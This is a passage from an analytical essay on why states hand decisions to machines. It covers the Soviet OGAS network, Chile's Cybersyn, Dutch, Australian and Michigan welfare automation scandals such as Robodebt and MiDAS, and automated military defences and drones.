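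The Soviet leadership returned to Glushkov's plan in 1970, when it was abandoning the 1965 reform in favour of tighter central control. Soviet industry was also about to produce better computers, and the United States had launched ARPANET, the research network from which the internet developed. On 1 October Glushkov went to the Kremlin to present OGAS to the Politburo. According to The Calvert Journal, Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised their support but did not attend. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, won approval for a counterproposal that allowed computers at important production sites but no network to link them.

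BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports a rumour that Garbuzov feared OGAS would upset the balance of power between his ministry and the Central Statistical Administration. The counterproposal is consistent with this motive, because separate computers would not give a rival agency a view of the whole economy. It is equally consistent with a finance minister's usual wish to save money. Kuteinikov found that records of the highest-level discussions were still closed, so accounts of motive rest largely on memoirs and inference.

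The Politburo left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved", as Peters puts it in a passage quoted in the review of *How Not to Network a Nation* on Danny Reviews. A decree of 8 October assigned scientists and ministries to work on a new design, which took them another ten years.

| | Draft of 1964 | Draft of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Manage the economy through a new system | Supply information and calculations to existing agencies |
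| Computer centres | Mostly shared between ministries | 200 shared, 2,500 serving groups of users, 22,500 for individual organisations |
| Cost of the network | 5 billion roubles | 40 billion roubles |

The government approved the 1980 draft, with completion planned for 1990. By keeping their own centres, ministries had raised the network's cost eightfold and removed the feature that was meant to make it worthwhile.

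### What the ministries built instead

Meanwhile, Petro Shelest, who led the Communist Party in Ukraine, had told Glushkov to stop promoting OGAS and concentrate on systems for factories. Glushkov's institute had already sent a team of fifteen to a television factory in Lviv, where they installed a production management system within two years. A second system, at a radio plant in Kuntsevo near Moscow, became the model for 600 more in nine ministries that supplied the armed forces.

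The plan for a common design largely failed, even in the defence industry. Glushkov recalled that one ministry adopted it widely and another to a small degree, while ministries that already had their own systems refused to change them.

Soviet organisations nevertheless introduced 6,900 automated management systems between 1966 and June 1984, including more than 3,300 in enterprises and about 3,200 in government departments. Work on the network meant to connect them began only in the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s it had 21 main centres, which served over 2,000 enterprises and organisations.

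These systems did little to move decisions from people to machines. In Gerovitch's account, the government introduced them without changing the structure of management or the balance of power. Many took five to ten years to design. The computers were usually in separate centres, and managers in the same enterprise often did not understand them or trust the results. Kuteinikov reports that the systems were not very profitable because they did so little to improve management. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters's book, reports, however, that decision-support systems brought some benefits to local centres and industries.

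There is also little sign that computers replaced the million clerks. Gerovitch reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 per citizen. The increase may partly reflect a change in what statisticians counted, and computers may not have caused all of it, but it is hard to reconcile with a large saving in administrative work. A factory manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures. Computing also created new offices, and Grebnev, in *The Soviet Economy*, describes the Main Computing Centre as the largest unit of Gosplan.

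### Three explanations of the failure

Gerovitch attributes the problem to the reformers' dependence on the state. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". They needed ministries to adopt their computers, and the ministries used the computers to protect their own power. On this account, a completed network might only have strengthened the existing hierarchy.

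Peters puts more weight on conflict among the institutions. On paper, the Soviet economy was a strict hierarchy, but in practice officials answered to several competing authorities and pursued their own interests. Peters contrasts this with ARPANET, which grew out of state subsidies and cooperative research, and concludes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". An earlier draft of his argument, summarised in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, also attributes the Soviet networks' failure to their overly broad design.

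That criticism of the design weakens the comparison with ARPANET. American researchers wanted to share computers, whereas Glushkov wanted to reorganise how an entire economy was managed, so he would probably have met more resistance in any country. Furtherfield also objects that Peters uses the failure of OGAS to portray the Soviet Union as corrupt and gives its cyberneticians too little credit for what they achieved.

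In *Technology and Decision Making*, written while the project was still under way, the political scientist William Conyngham (1980) describes OGAS as the technological version of reform, an alternative and successor to the failed economic reforms of 1965. This helps explain why the project began when it did more than why it failed. Leaders who had given up on making enterprises more independent could still hope to improve central control. The project ended after Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave enterprises more freedom in 1987, which removed much of the need for a national plan.

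Gerovitch and Peters would probably disagree about what a determined leader could have achieved. If Peters is right, a powerful state committee might have overruled the ministries and completed the network, as similar bodies had done for the space and nuclear programmes. Glushkov asked for such a committee, but the Politburo refused. If Gerovitch is right, the committee might have built the network without making planning more rational, because officials would have kept feeding it false figures. The archives support Peters on why the network remained incomplete, since Kuteinikov also names ministries' interests as the main obstacle. Gerovitch's account of how officials used computers fits the record of the 6,900 separate systems they did get.

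### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Chile's attempt was more modest. By 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many companies but lacked experienced people to manage them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help. The result was Project Cybersyn, which the New East Digital Archive describes as an attempt to make planning more rational and more democratic through a national network of telex machines.

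Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the standard history of Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures to Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. The system would warn a factory's own managers first, and higher officials only if the problem persisted. It was therefore designed to detect problems automatically and leave people to decide what to do about them. Its greatest practical success required even less automation. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were needed and direct the trucks still running.

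Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their factories. Medina found that this rarely happened, because the engineers dealt mostly with managers. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, before most of it was in regular use. Cybersyn shows that a government with too many decisions to make can respond with software that keeps people involved in them, but it did not last long enough to show whether the government would have kept involving them.

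### How the three views fare

Planned economies provide the best evidence for the market view's claim that institutions outside the market can resist pressure to automate. Soviet ministries could refuse to share data for two decades because refusing did not lose them customers or force them to close. They competed with each other for money and authority, and could lose both by sharing a network. A firm under pressure to cut its costs would have had more reason to give up some independence for a cheaper shared system. The Soviet case fits less well with the claim that the pressure itself comes from the market, because Soviet leaders commissioned a computerised system for managing the economy in 1962, and returned to the idea in 1970, although no market competitor threatened them.

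The Cold War helped put automation on the agenda, and ARPANET helped revive OGAS in 1970. Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the defence industry and later became defence minister, backed Glushkov and offered to introduce part of OGAS in that industry. This fits the prediction that rivalry between states has most effect close to the armed forces. But the rivalry did not make the defence ministries accept a common system or the army share its computers. Each could compete with the United States in its own area while obstructing a project that might have helped the whole country.

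The view that those in charge want fewer human decision-makers fits the Soviet case only if one specifies who is in charge. A minister could gain from a system that made factories report more fully to the ministry, but lose from one that made the ministry report more fully to the Politburo. This would explain why ministries and enterprises introduced thousands of separate systems while OGAS, the network meant to link them, stalled. Even the Politburo was divided. Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party secretary, told Glushkov that a speech to a plant's workers raised its efficiency by 5%, more than the 2% that OGAS offered. Kirilenko's authority rested on mobilising people, so automation threatened him as well as his subordinates.

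### Whether better machines would have changed the outcome

Soviet computers were scarce and unreliable. Lithuania had only nine in 1968. The Moscow institute responsible for the economics of the network received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Later machines still had too little memory, and organisations lacked programmers to use them well. These limits explain much of the separate systems' disappointing performance and would probably have delayed a national network even if every ministry had supported it.

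Technical limits and cost do not explain why officials accepted computers but resisted connecting them. By December 1978, engineers had exchanged data between computers in Moscow, Riga, Kyiv, Tashkent and Tomsk, so links between distant cities were possible. Cheaper machines would have weakened the Finance Ministry's objection to the cost, but they would also have made it easier for each ministry to buy its own system, which is how the 1960s plan for a shared network failed.

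More capable machines could have detected false reports. In the steelworks example, a program that compared coal deliveries with furnace temperatures and steel output might work out that a tonne of steel needs 0.5 tonnes of coal, whatever the director claims. But managers would then have had more reason to keep their data from the program. Even accurate figures would not have given them a reason to economise, because a factory that revealed its reserves could still expect a higher target the next year.

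Even with modern AI, a state with the same institutions might therefore fail again to build a single system for the whole economy, unless its leaders could force ministries to open their records. Replacing clerks within each ministry would be much easier, because a minister could do that without sharing information with anyone, and the software would no longer need a separate computer centre, years of design work or a large staff to run it.

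## How welfare and tax offices came to decide cases without officials

The Dutch education ministry, which awarded student grants, is an early example of a ministry replacing its own clerks. Until the mid-1960s, its officials judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes called students to ask how they were doing. Their judgement could be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, report that a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and that the head of the department turned down students he had seen arriving by car.

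### How the officials disappeared

The ministry first used computers to store students' details and print decisions. Automating each step then forced the ministry to standardise the step before it. A computer that prints letters needs a limited set of possible decisions, those decisions need standard grounds, and the grounds determine what the application form must ask. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. The official was still formally responsible but had little real control.

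A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and a new agency employed form processors instead of the old officials. The processors typed in the students' answers, and the computer decided without their input. A person considered the case only if the student objected. In the 1990s, students began to send in their data electronically, and even the typing started to disappear.

Bovens and Zouridis generalise this history into three stages. They take the term *street-level bureaucracy* from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used it for agencies whose front-line staff deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion.

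| Stage | Who decides a case | Who has discretion | Dutch student grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who deals with the applicant | That official | Until the mid-1960s |
| Screen-level | An official and a computer, with the computer increasingly in the lead | The official, within narrowing limits | Mid-1960s to mid-1990s |
| System-level | Software, unless someone objects | The people who design the system | From about 1996 |

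The labels are slightly misleading about when officials stopped deciding cases. Grant officials had stopped by 1986 at the latest, but the system-level stage starts ten years later because Bovens and Zouridis count an agency as screen-level while people still type in the forms.

Dutch traffic fines changed much faster. A police officer could once let a speeding driver off with a warning. If the officer issued a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor and then a judge looked at the circumstances again. In 1990 the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency. Cameras now photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and the agency's computer sent the fine. No official with legal training saw the case unless the driver appealed. Even then, under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine on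 the grounds that a road sign was missing.

In both cases the law changed along with the technology. Computers handle rules of the form "if these facts hold, pay this amount" much more easily than instructions to weigh several interests. Bovens and Zouridis also expect automation where a centralised agency handles a large number of similar cases, and where managers who want efficiency support the lawyers and system designers. None of these conditions involves a competitor or a foreign rival. They argue that once an agency has bought software, it comes under further pressure to centralise, formalise its rules and standardise its work, which makes the next system easier to introduce.

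This supports the view that pressure can come from inside the state, but only for what they call "decision-making factories". They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change similarly. They also see a real gain for the public, because software does not take into account what an official might notice from the window, such as whether an applicant came by car. They cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them.

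Someone still has to interpret the law when software decides cases. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. The software applied their interpretation to everyone, and an administrative court later rejected it.

### Automation that caused little trouble

By the mid-2010s, software made most of the decisions in some large Dutch agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives the example of child benefit. When a municipality registers a birth, a computer at the Social Insurance Bank prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a fraud risk or because the family had links abroad and the records were incomplete. The tax authority's computers decided about 90% of the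 11 million income tax returns submitted each year, leaving roughly 1.1 million for officials.

Child benefit suits automation because entitlement depends mostly on facts already in registers, such as a child's age, as with the Finnish benefits that Kela awards automatically. Automation also helps parents, who in a standard case only have to check one form. The weak point is the data that agencies share. Other government bodies use the income figure from the tax return to decide means-tested benefits, so one wrong figure can affect decisions by several agencies that never examined it.

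Swedish municipalities automated decisions on a benefit that requires more judgement. In 2017 the town of Trelleborg began using software to decide repeat applications for social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who cannot support themselves. Caseworkers still handled first applications. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that the number of caseworkers on these claims had fallen from 11 to 3. The town said the change would give applicants faster answers and free staff to help people find work, and other municipalities set out to copy it. In Kungsbacka, one of those municipalities, most of the caseworkers resigned in protest.

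Trelleborg had no competitor or enemy, so it is good evidence that a public body may, for its own reasons, cut the number of people who decide cases. It is weaker evidence that the software decided well. Few complaints could mean few errors, but people on social assistance may also be reluctant to complain, and the first application had at least been checked by a caseworker who already knew the claimant.

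### Robodebt: the work that disappeared

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the earnings that welfare claimants declared with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. DHS had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 of them, so it picked those with the highest risk. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the claimant. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

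The scheme that DHS introduced from 2015, which Australians came to call Robodebt, removed most of this work. DHS wrote to claimants telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017), DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17, 39 times the earlier number.

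Better software explains only part of this increase. Among the savings, Glenn lists automatic letters and online calculation, but also that DHS stopped using its legal powers to get information from employers. Claimants now had to find it themselves, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The system left out the most expensive part of the compliance officer's job, establishing what someone had actually earned.

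An example with simplified rates shows why that mattered. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full $500 for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares no earnings in that time, so she owes nothing.

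Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, this comes to $1,000 each, and someone with earnings of $1,000 would be entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50.

The system therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,435. Employers only had to state the financial year. If hers had given the exact dates of her job, the system could have spread the $26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt.

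Glenn found that averaging could also favour claimants. Someone who received the benefit all year, earned $400 in every second fortnight and declared none of it would owe $150 for each of 13 fortnights, or $1,950. Averaging would spread those earnings to $200 a fortnight and produce a debt of $50 for each of 26 fortnights, or $1,300. The method could make a debt too high or too low, but only people whose debts were too high had a reason to complain.

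### What the Australian documents record about motive

The scheme is unusually well documented because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could draw on internal papers and public hearings. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), treats savings as central. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this scheme. To achieve that, DHS aimed to reduce, and preferably eliminate, its staff's involvement. The scheme's designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

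Politics mattered as well as money. The government elected in 2013 had made budget control and debt reduction priorities, and in January 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The DHS officials who designed the scheme could see that ministers would welcome a proposal to recover money at low cost, so no minister had to ask for automation.

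Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and falsely said that how income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior DHS official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the submission. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

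Software removed discretion from thousands of routine decisions, but ministers still depended on officials to describe the software to them. This result is awkward for the theory of agency loss. The documents are mainly about cost and contain little evidence that Cabinet wanted automation in order to get more faithful administration, though it would have been disappointed if it had.

From September 2016 DHS sent out 20,000 notifications a week, and by the new year newspapers were reporting many cases of people with debts they did not owe. DHS paused the system in January 2017 to improve it, then resumed. The problem had been visible in earlier pilots, in which only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many former claimants had moved or no longer checked their government accounts, so they were likely to get a debt based on averaged income without knowing that DHS had asked them anything.

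### How many people, and how many errors

Estimates of the number of people affected differ. A Senate committee's 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that about 433,000 people were affected, with $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts. DHS pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people and puts the total cost at $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

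The error rate is harder to establish. The 20% figure that circulated in early 2017 was roughly the share of cases in which DHS raised no debt after contact with the claimant. Glenn objected that this was not an error rate, since the old manual reviews had ended without a debt about as often. That is a fair point about the letters, because a discrepancy is only a reason to ask the claimant for an explanation. But the figure does not cover debts that DHS raised against people who never replied. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging in calculating the debts of 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

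Averaging alone could not legally establish any of these debts. Some of the people had probably received too much, but DHS had not collected the evidence needed to tell which ones.

The ombudsman's report also concluded that the system complied with the law. That conclusion deserves little weight, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation.

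Employing officials to apply the rule was not enough to prevent harm when their instructions told them to treat an average as proof. In an interim phase that began in July 2015, DHS staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand and raised debts from the employer's annual figures if nobody responded. The online phase that followed had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). An official who looked at the woman's file might have noticed that she had been out of work for half the year.

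Automation mattered because of scale. DHS planned to do in one year what would have taken 39 years at its old rate of 20,000 reviews a year. If a small staff had applied the same bad rule, it would have harmed fewer people, and complaints would have had more time to reach someone who could stop it. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A government can therefore remove people from decisions with little more than tax records and simple arithmetic.

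### Michigan: software that found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated judgements about whether claimants were honest, as well as calculations. Its staff used to examine suspicious claims and decide whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could decide this without them.

In a later lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS compared their reports with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings over fortnights. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, and automatically found fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. Many never saw the questions because the agency had put them in online accounts that people stopped using once they found work.

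Giest and Klievink (2022) report in *More than a digital system* that about a third of the agency's staff who dealt directly with the public lost their jobs because of the new system. They say the reform came with a new idea about tackling fraud, that software could do it faster and more accurately than people. After criticism, the agency had to create new posts to oversee the system and its data.

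MiDAS was less accurate than expected. The agency reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015 and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. That is about 34,000 false findings by software alone and 10,000 with human involvement.

The comparison between the 85% and 44% error rates is the best available measure of what a person added, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff may have seen easier ones. Because 44% of the cases they handled were still wrong, staff evidently did not examine many cases properly, or started from what the system had told them.

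Michigan also had a financial interest in finding fraud. Anyone it found guilty had to repay the benefit and could face a penalty of four times the amount, so a person wrongly accused over a $1,000 benefit could owe $5,000 before interest. Press reports said the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in roughly five years. The system's errors brought in money, whereas an overcautious caseworker's errors would have lost some, though this does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise revenue. In the replacement model's terms, the agency's share of the harm could even be negative until claimants sued.

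### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials kept more of the decisions in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's benefits office paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for an official to examine, a choice officials would otherwise have made themselves. Low-risk applications went through automatically. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who examined the files received no explanation of why the model had given a family a high score, and that the model counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

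Political pressure to stop fraud is the best-documented motive. In 2013 Dutch media revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits and then leave, and politicians of almost every party demanded tougher checks. According to Amnesty, the benefits office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

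In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed a harsh law, an even harsher application of it, and officials who treated groups of parents as suspects. The office might reclaim all of the €10,000 a family had received if the family could not show that it had paid the last €200 of its own contribution. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

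An error rate like Michigan's would be hard to calculate for the Dutch case, because the model selected people for investigation but officials set the amount of the debt. Courts upheld the officials' reading of the law for years. Giest and Klievink describe how the Dutch organisation's structure changed only gradually while its officials' work changed radically, which led to faulty decisions. The officials were dealing with people the model had already flagged as suspect, but they kept their jobs and made decisions every day, so it would be misleading to say that machines replaced them.

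### Discretion that survives

Some researchers think Bovens and Zouridis exaggerate how much discretion disappears. Caseworkers who type in the facts can often influence the result by how they describe them. Zouridis and colleagues accept this for areas where the law is complex, and discuss several studies that support it. Inspectors whose work became electronic acted strategically to protect their freedom. In two Dutch cases, Jorna and Wagenaar found that operational staff still interpreted rules and made choices, but their managers could no longer see them do it. Automation had replaced conversations about difficult cases with forms and management reports.

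Software may not give superiors the obedience they hoped for, because an official who once asked a supervisor for an exception might now enter a different code and tell nobody. The superior would see uniform decisions in the reports and conclude that officials no longer departed from their instructions.

The largest test among these studies is in *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021), which surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority. In 2018 the authority was introducing INSPECT, a system in which inspectors entered their observations and received a verdict on whether a business had complied with the rules. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. The survey went to all 1,153 inspectors who made visits, and 549 completed it, including 82 who used INSPECT.

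Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how much the authority's enforcement policy felt like a harness in which they could not easily move. They also answered questions about three aspects of their style: how strictly they applied rules, how much they explained the rules and considered circumstances, and how much they took into account the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors.

INSPECT users felt they had slightly less discretion than their colleagues. The correlation of −0.11 corresponds to about 0.7 points on the scale, and use of the system accounts for only about 1% of the variation between inspectors. The effect was significant only at the 10% level after adjustment for inspectors' general obedience to rules. Users also applied rules more strictly and, contrary to de Boer and Raaphorst's expectations, took more account of others' opinions. They explained rules and considered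 circumstances about as much as their colleagues did. The small loss of perceived discretion did not explain the differences in style.

The result gives little support to the claim that discretion disappears as soon as software is introduced, but it cannot show that discretion survives full automation, because these inspectors still visited businesses and recorded what they saw. The survey also compared users with non-users at only one moment, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and it measured discretion with a single question about policy rather than software. In April 2019 the minister stopped INSPECT because of its cost and poor management, so nobody could find out whether inspectors would have felt more constrained over time.

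Officials' discretion therefore seems to depend on what is left for them to observe. A food inspector has to judge whether a kitchen is clean, and the system has no information about the kitchen until the inspector describes it. A Dutch tax official has no similar advantage, because the computer already has the employer's records.

### Were contractors the real source of pressure?

Market pressure might still have led welfare offices to automate, either through software vendors or through the contracts, targets and financial incentives that many governments have borrowed from business since the 1980s.

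The timing of the Dutch cases is evidence against the view that market-style management drove automation. The education ministry began to automate student grants in the mid-1960s, long before such management became fashionable, and its officials mostly accepted the computer's decisions by the early 1980s. Later reforms may have accelerated the process, but the officials who had once known the students were gone by the 1990s, when managers of the grants agency were speaking of "customers".

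In Australia, DHS employees devised the essential features of Robodebt, and private firms became involved later. Debt collectors pursued people after the system had calculated their debts, and the consultancy PwC came in to help with operational problems in 2017, when the scheme was already running. Both had an interest in keeping the scheme going, but their involvement doesn't explain why the department proposed it. The Michigan case is less clear. Private companies built MiDAS and supplied its fraud-detection tools, and a vendor that promises to find more fraud than caseworkers do has a reason to exaggerate. Even so, the state chose to let the system make findings alone and to dismiss staff before anyone had properly tested its accuracy.

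In 1998 Australia became the first country to put its entire public employment service out to competitive contract, and it fully privatised the service in 2003. In *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) interpret this partly as an attempt to control how front-line workers used their discretion. A government that pays contractors by results hopes that their advisers will do what it wants without close supervision.

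The government then began to replace those advisers too. It piloted an online service from 2018 and planned to introduce it from mid-2022 for everyone it considered ready for work. The service generates a plan of what each jobseeker must do, records whether they have done it and adds demerit points if they have not. The points trigger sanctions at certain thresholds. People with the most serious difficulties still see an adviser.

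Contractors probably did not want automation, since it took away many of their clients. Contracting and automation look more like two attempts by the same government to save money and make front-line decisions more uniform. Considine and colleagues also point out that jobseekers can benefit, because they no longer have to travel to appointments that many find humiliating. But a person with an unusual problem may have no one to explain it to.

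Market-style management may still have indirectly made automation more likely. Once a government describes a service as a list of measurable outputs, it has much of what a programmer needs to automate the service. Contracting also weakens the ties between an agency and the people who deal with claimants, so fewer people inside the agency can warn that a rule will fail. These effects make it easier to give in to pressure for savings, but they do not create that pressure, which the Dutch ministry faced without them.

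### Benefit decisions in 2026

Carney reports that all levels of Australian government increasingly use automated decisions and AI, and that a key reason is to improve efficiency and limit spending. Social security is an early target because of its size. Human services make up about a third of Australian government spending, so even a small percentage saved is a large sum.

Newer systems can do work that older ones left to people. MiDAS and Robodebt compared numbers, whereas language models can read a letter or a hearing transcript. Nevada's unemployment agency contracted with Google in 2024 for a system that drafts rulings on appeals, partly to clear a backlog. The state expected a draft to take about five minutes instead of several hours, though a human referee still has to review it. Automation has now reached the appeals that were supposed to correct it. In the Dutch systems of the 1990s,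 a person first looked at a case when it was appealed.

A referee who gets ten appeals a day, each with a finished draft, could use the time saved to read the evidence more carefully. If the agency responds by assigning fifty a day, the referee may do little more than the Dutch grant officials who pressed a button.

Contractors may also gain influence. In 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, announced a six-state trial to begin in January 2026. Private companies would use AI to help review whether certain treatments were justified, and would receive a share of the spending they prevented. A clinician must make any decision to refuse treatment. Unlike Robodebt, this arrangement directly rewards a private firm for refusals, so if they rise it will be difficult to tell whether the cause is the government's wish to save money or the contractor's.

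Australia has systems for deciding what support vulnerable people receive. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), someone can challenge a result with the department or at a tribunal, but the reviewer cannot replace the decision and can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.

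## Why armed forces give decisions to machines

Armies automate for some of the same reasons as benefit offices, such as heavy workloads and scarce staff, but they also have enemies who can exploit any delay. Four problems repeatedly lead them to hand decisions to machines: too little time to react, broken communications, a shortage of people and a demand for more targets. An army may automate simply because it has an enemy, or because that enemy is automating too. Only the second case can start the kind of race that the two-state game describes.

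| Problem | Does it need an enemy? | Does the enemy have to automate? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to react | Yes, one with fast weapons | No, but automated attacks make it worse |
| Broken communications | Usually, though hills and distance also cut links | No, jamming is enough |
| Too few people | No, but war makes it worse | No |
| Demand for more targets | Yes, but a much weaker one will do | No |

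### Seconds to react

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. The sinking helped persuade the US Navy to develop Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. Phalanx entered service in 1980. In automatic mode it searches for threats, tracks them and fires without an operator's command. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second might appear over the horizon 25 kilometres away and reach the ship 83 seconds later. Phalanx can hit it only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. The crew can decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic, but they don't have time to usefully review each burst.

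Leaving a warship's automatic Phalanx gun off can be fatal, but leaving it on also carries risks. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby, and killed 37 sailors. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and hit the *Missouri*.

Aegis, which coordinates the radar and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, has several settings. Crews can approve each launch, or let the system fire by preset rules unless someone stops it. Human error largely caused the worst failure on an Aegis ship, in July 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's inquiry found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People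 in a hurry can misread accurate data, so lack of time is a real argument for automation.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar. The crew had about a minute, received no identification signal from the aircraft and fired, killing both men on board. The British inquiry blamed overly broad classification criteria and training that did little to prepare crews for false alarms. It also found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, which left the crew largely on its own.

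Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators were reacting to a false missile track. They brought their launchers to readiness while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without anyone intending it to. A crew had approved the earlier shot at the Tornado, but this human check did not save the aircraft because the crew knew little beyond what the software showed.

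In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The task force also noted that real threats had been rare, with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and operators who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

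In these cases, Egyptian sailors and an Iraqi pilot, not machines, chose to attack and picked the targets. Even so, the speed of their missiles made it impractical for humans to approve each defensive shot. An enemy that coordinates hundreds of drones with software would leave even less time.

### When the link breaks

A drone pilot may have time to decide but no way to send the decision to the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, identifies this as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Most need a continuous link to an operator, and if jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, the drone falls or drifts off course.

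Ukraine's usual remedy for jamming leaves the choice of target to a person. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Few commanders would refuse the software even if the true gain were half as large.

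Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, worked similarly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course and find targets after losing the signal.

Russia's V2U attack drone, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator involved. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wreckage but not the orders Russian units receive. CSIS says at one point that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

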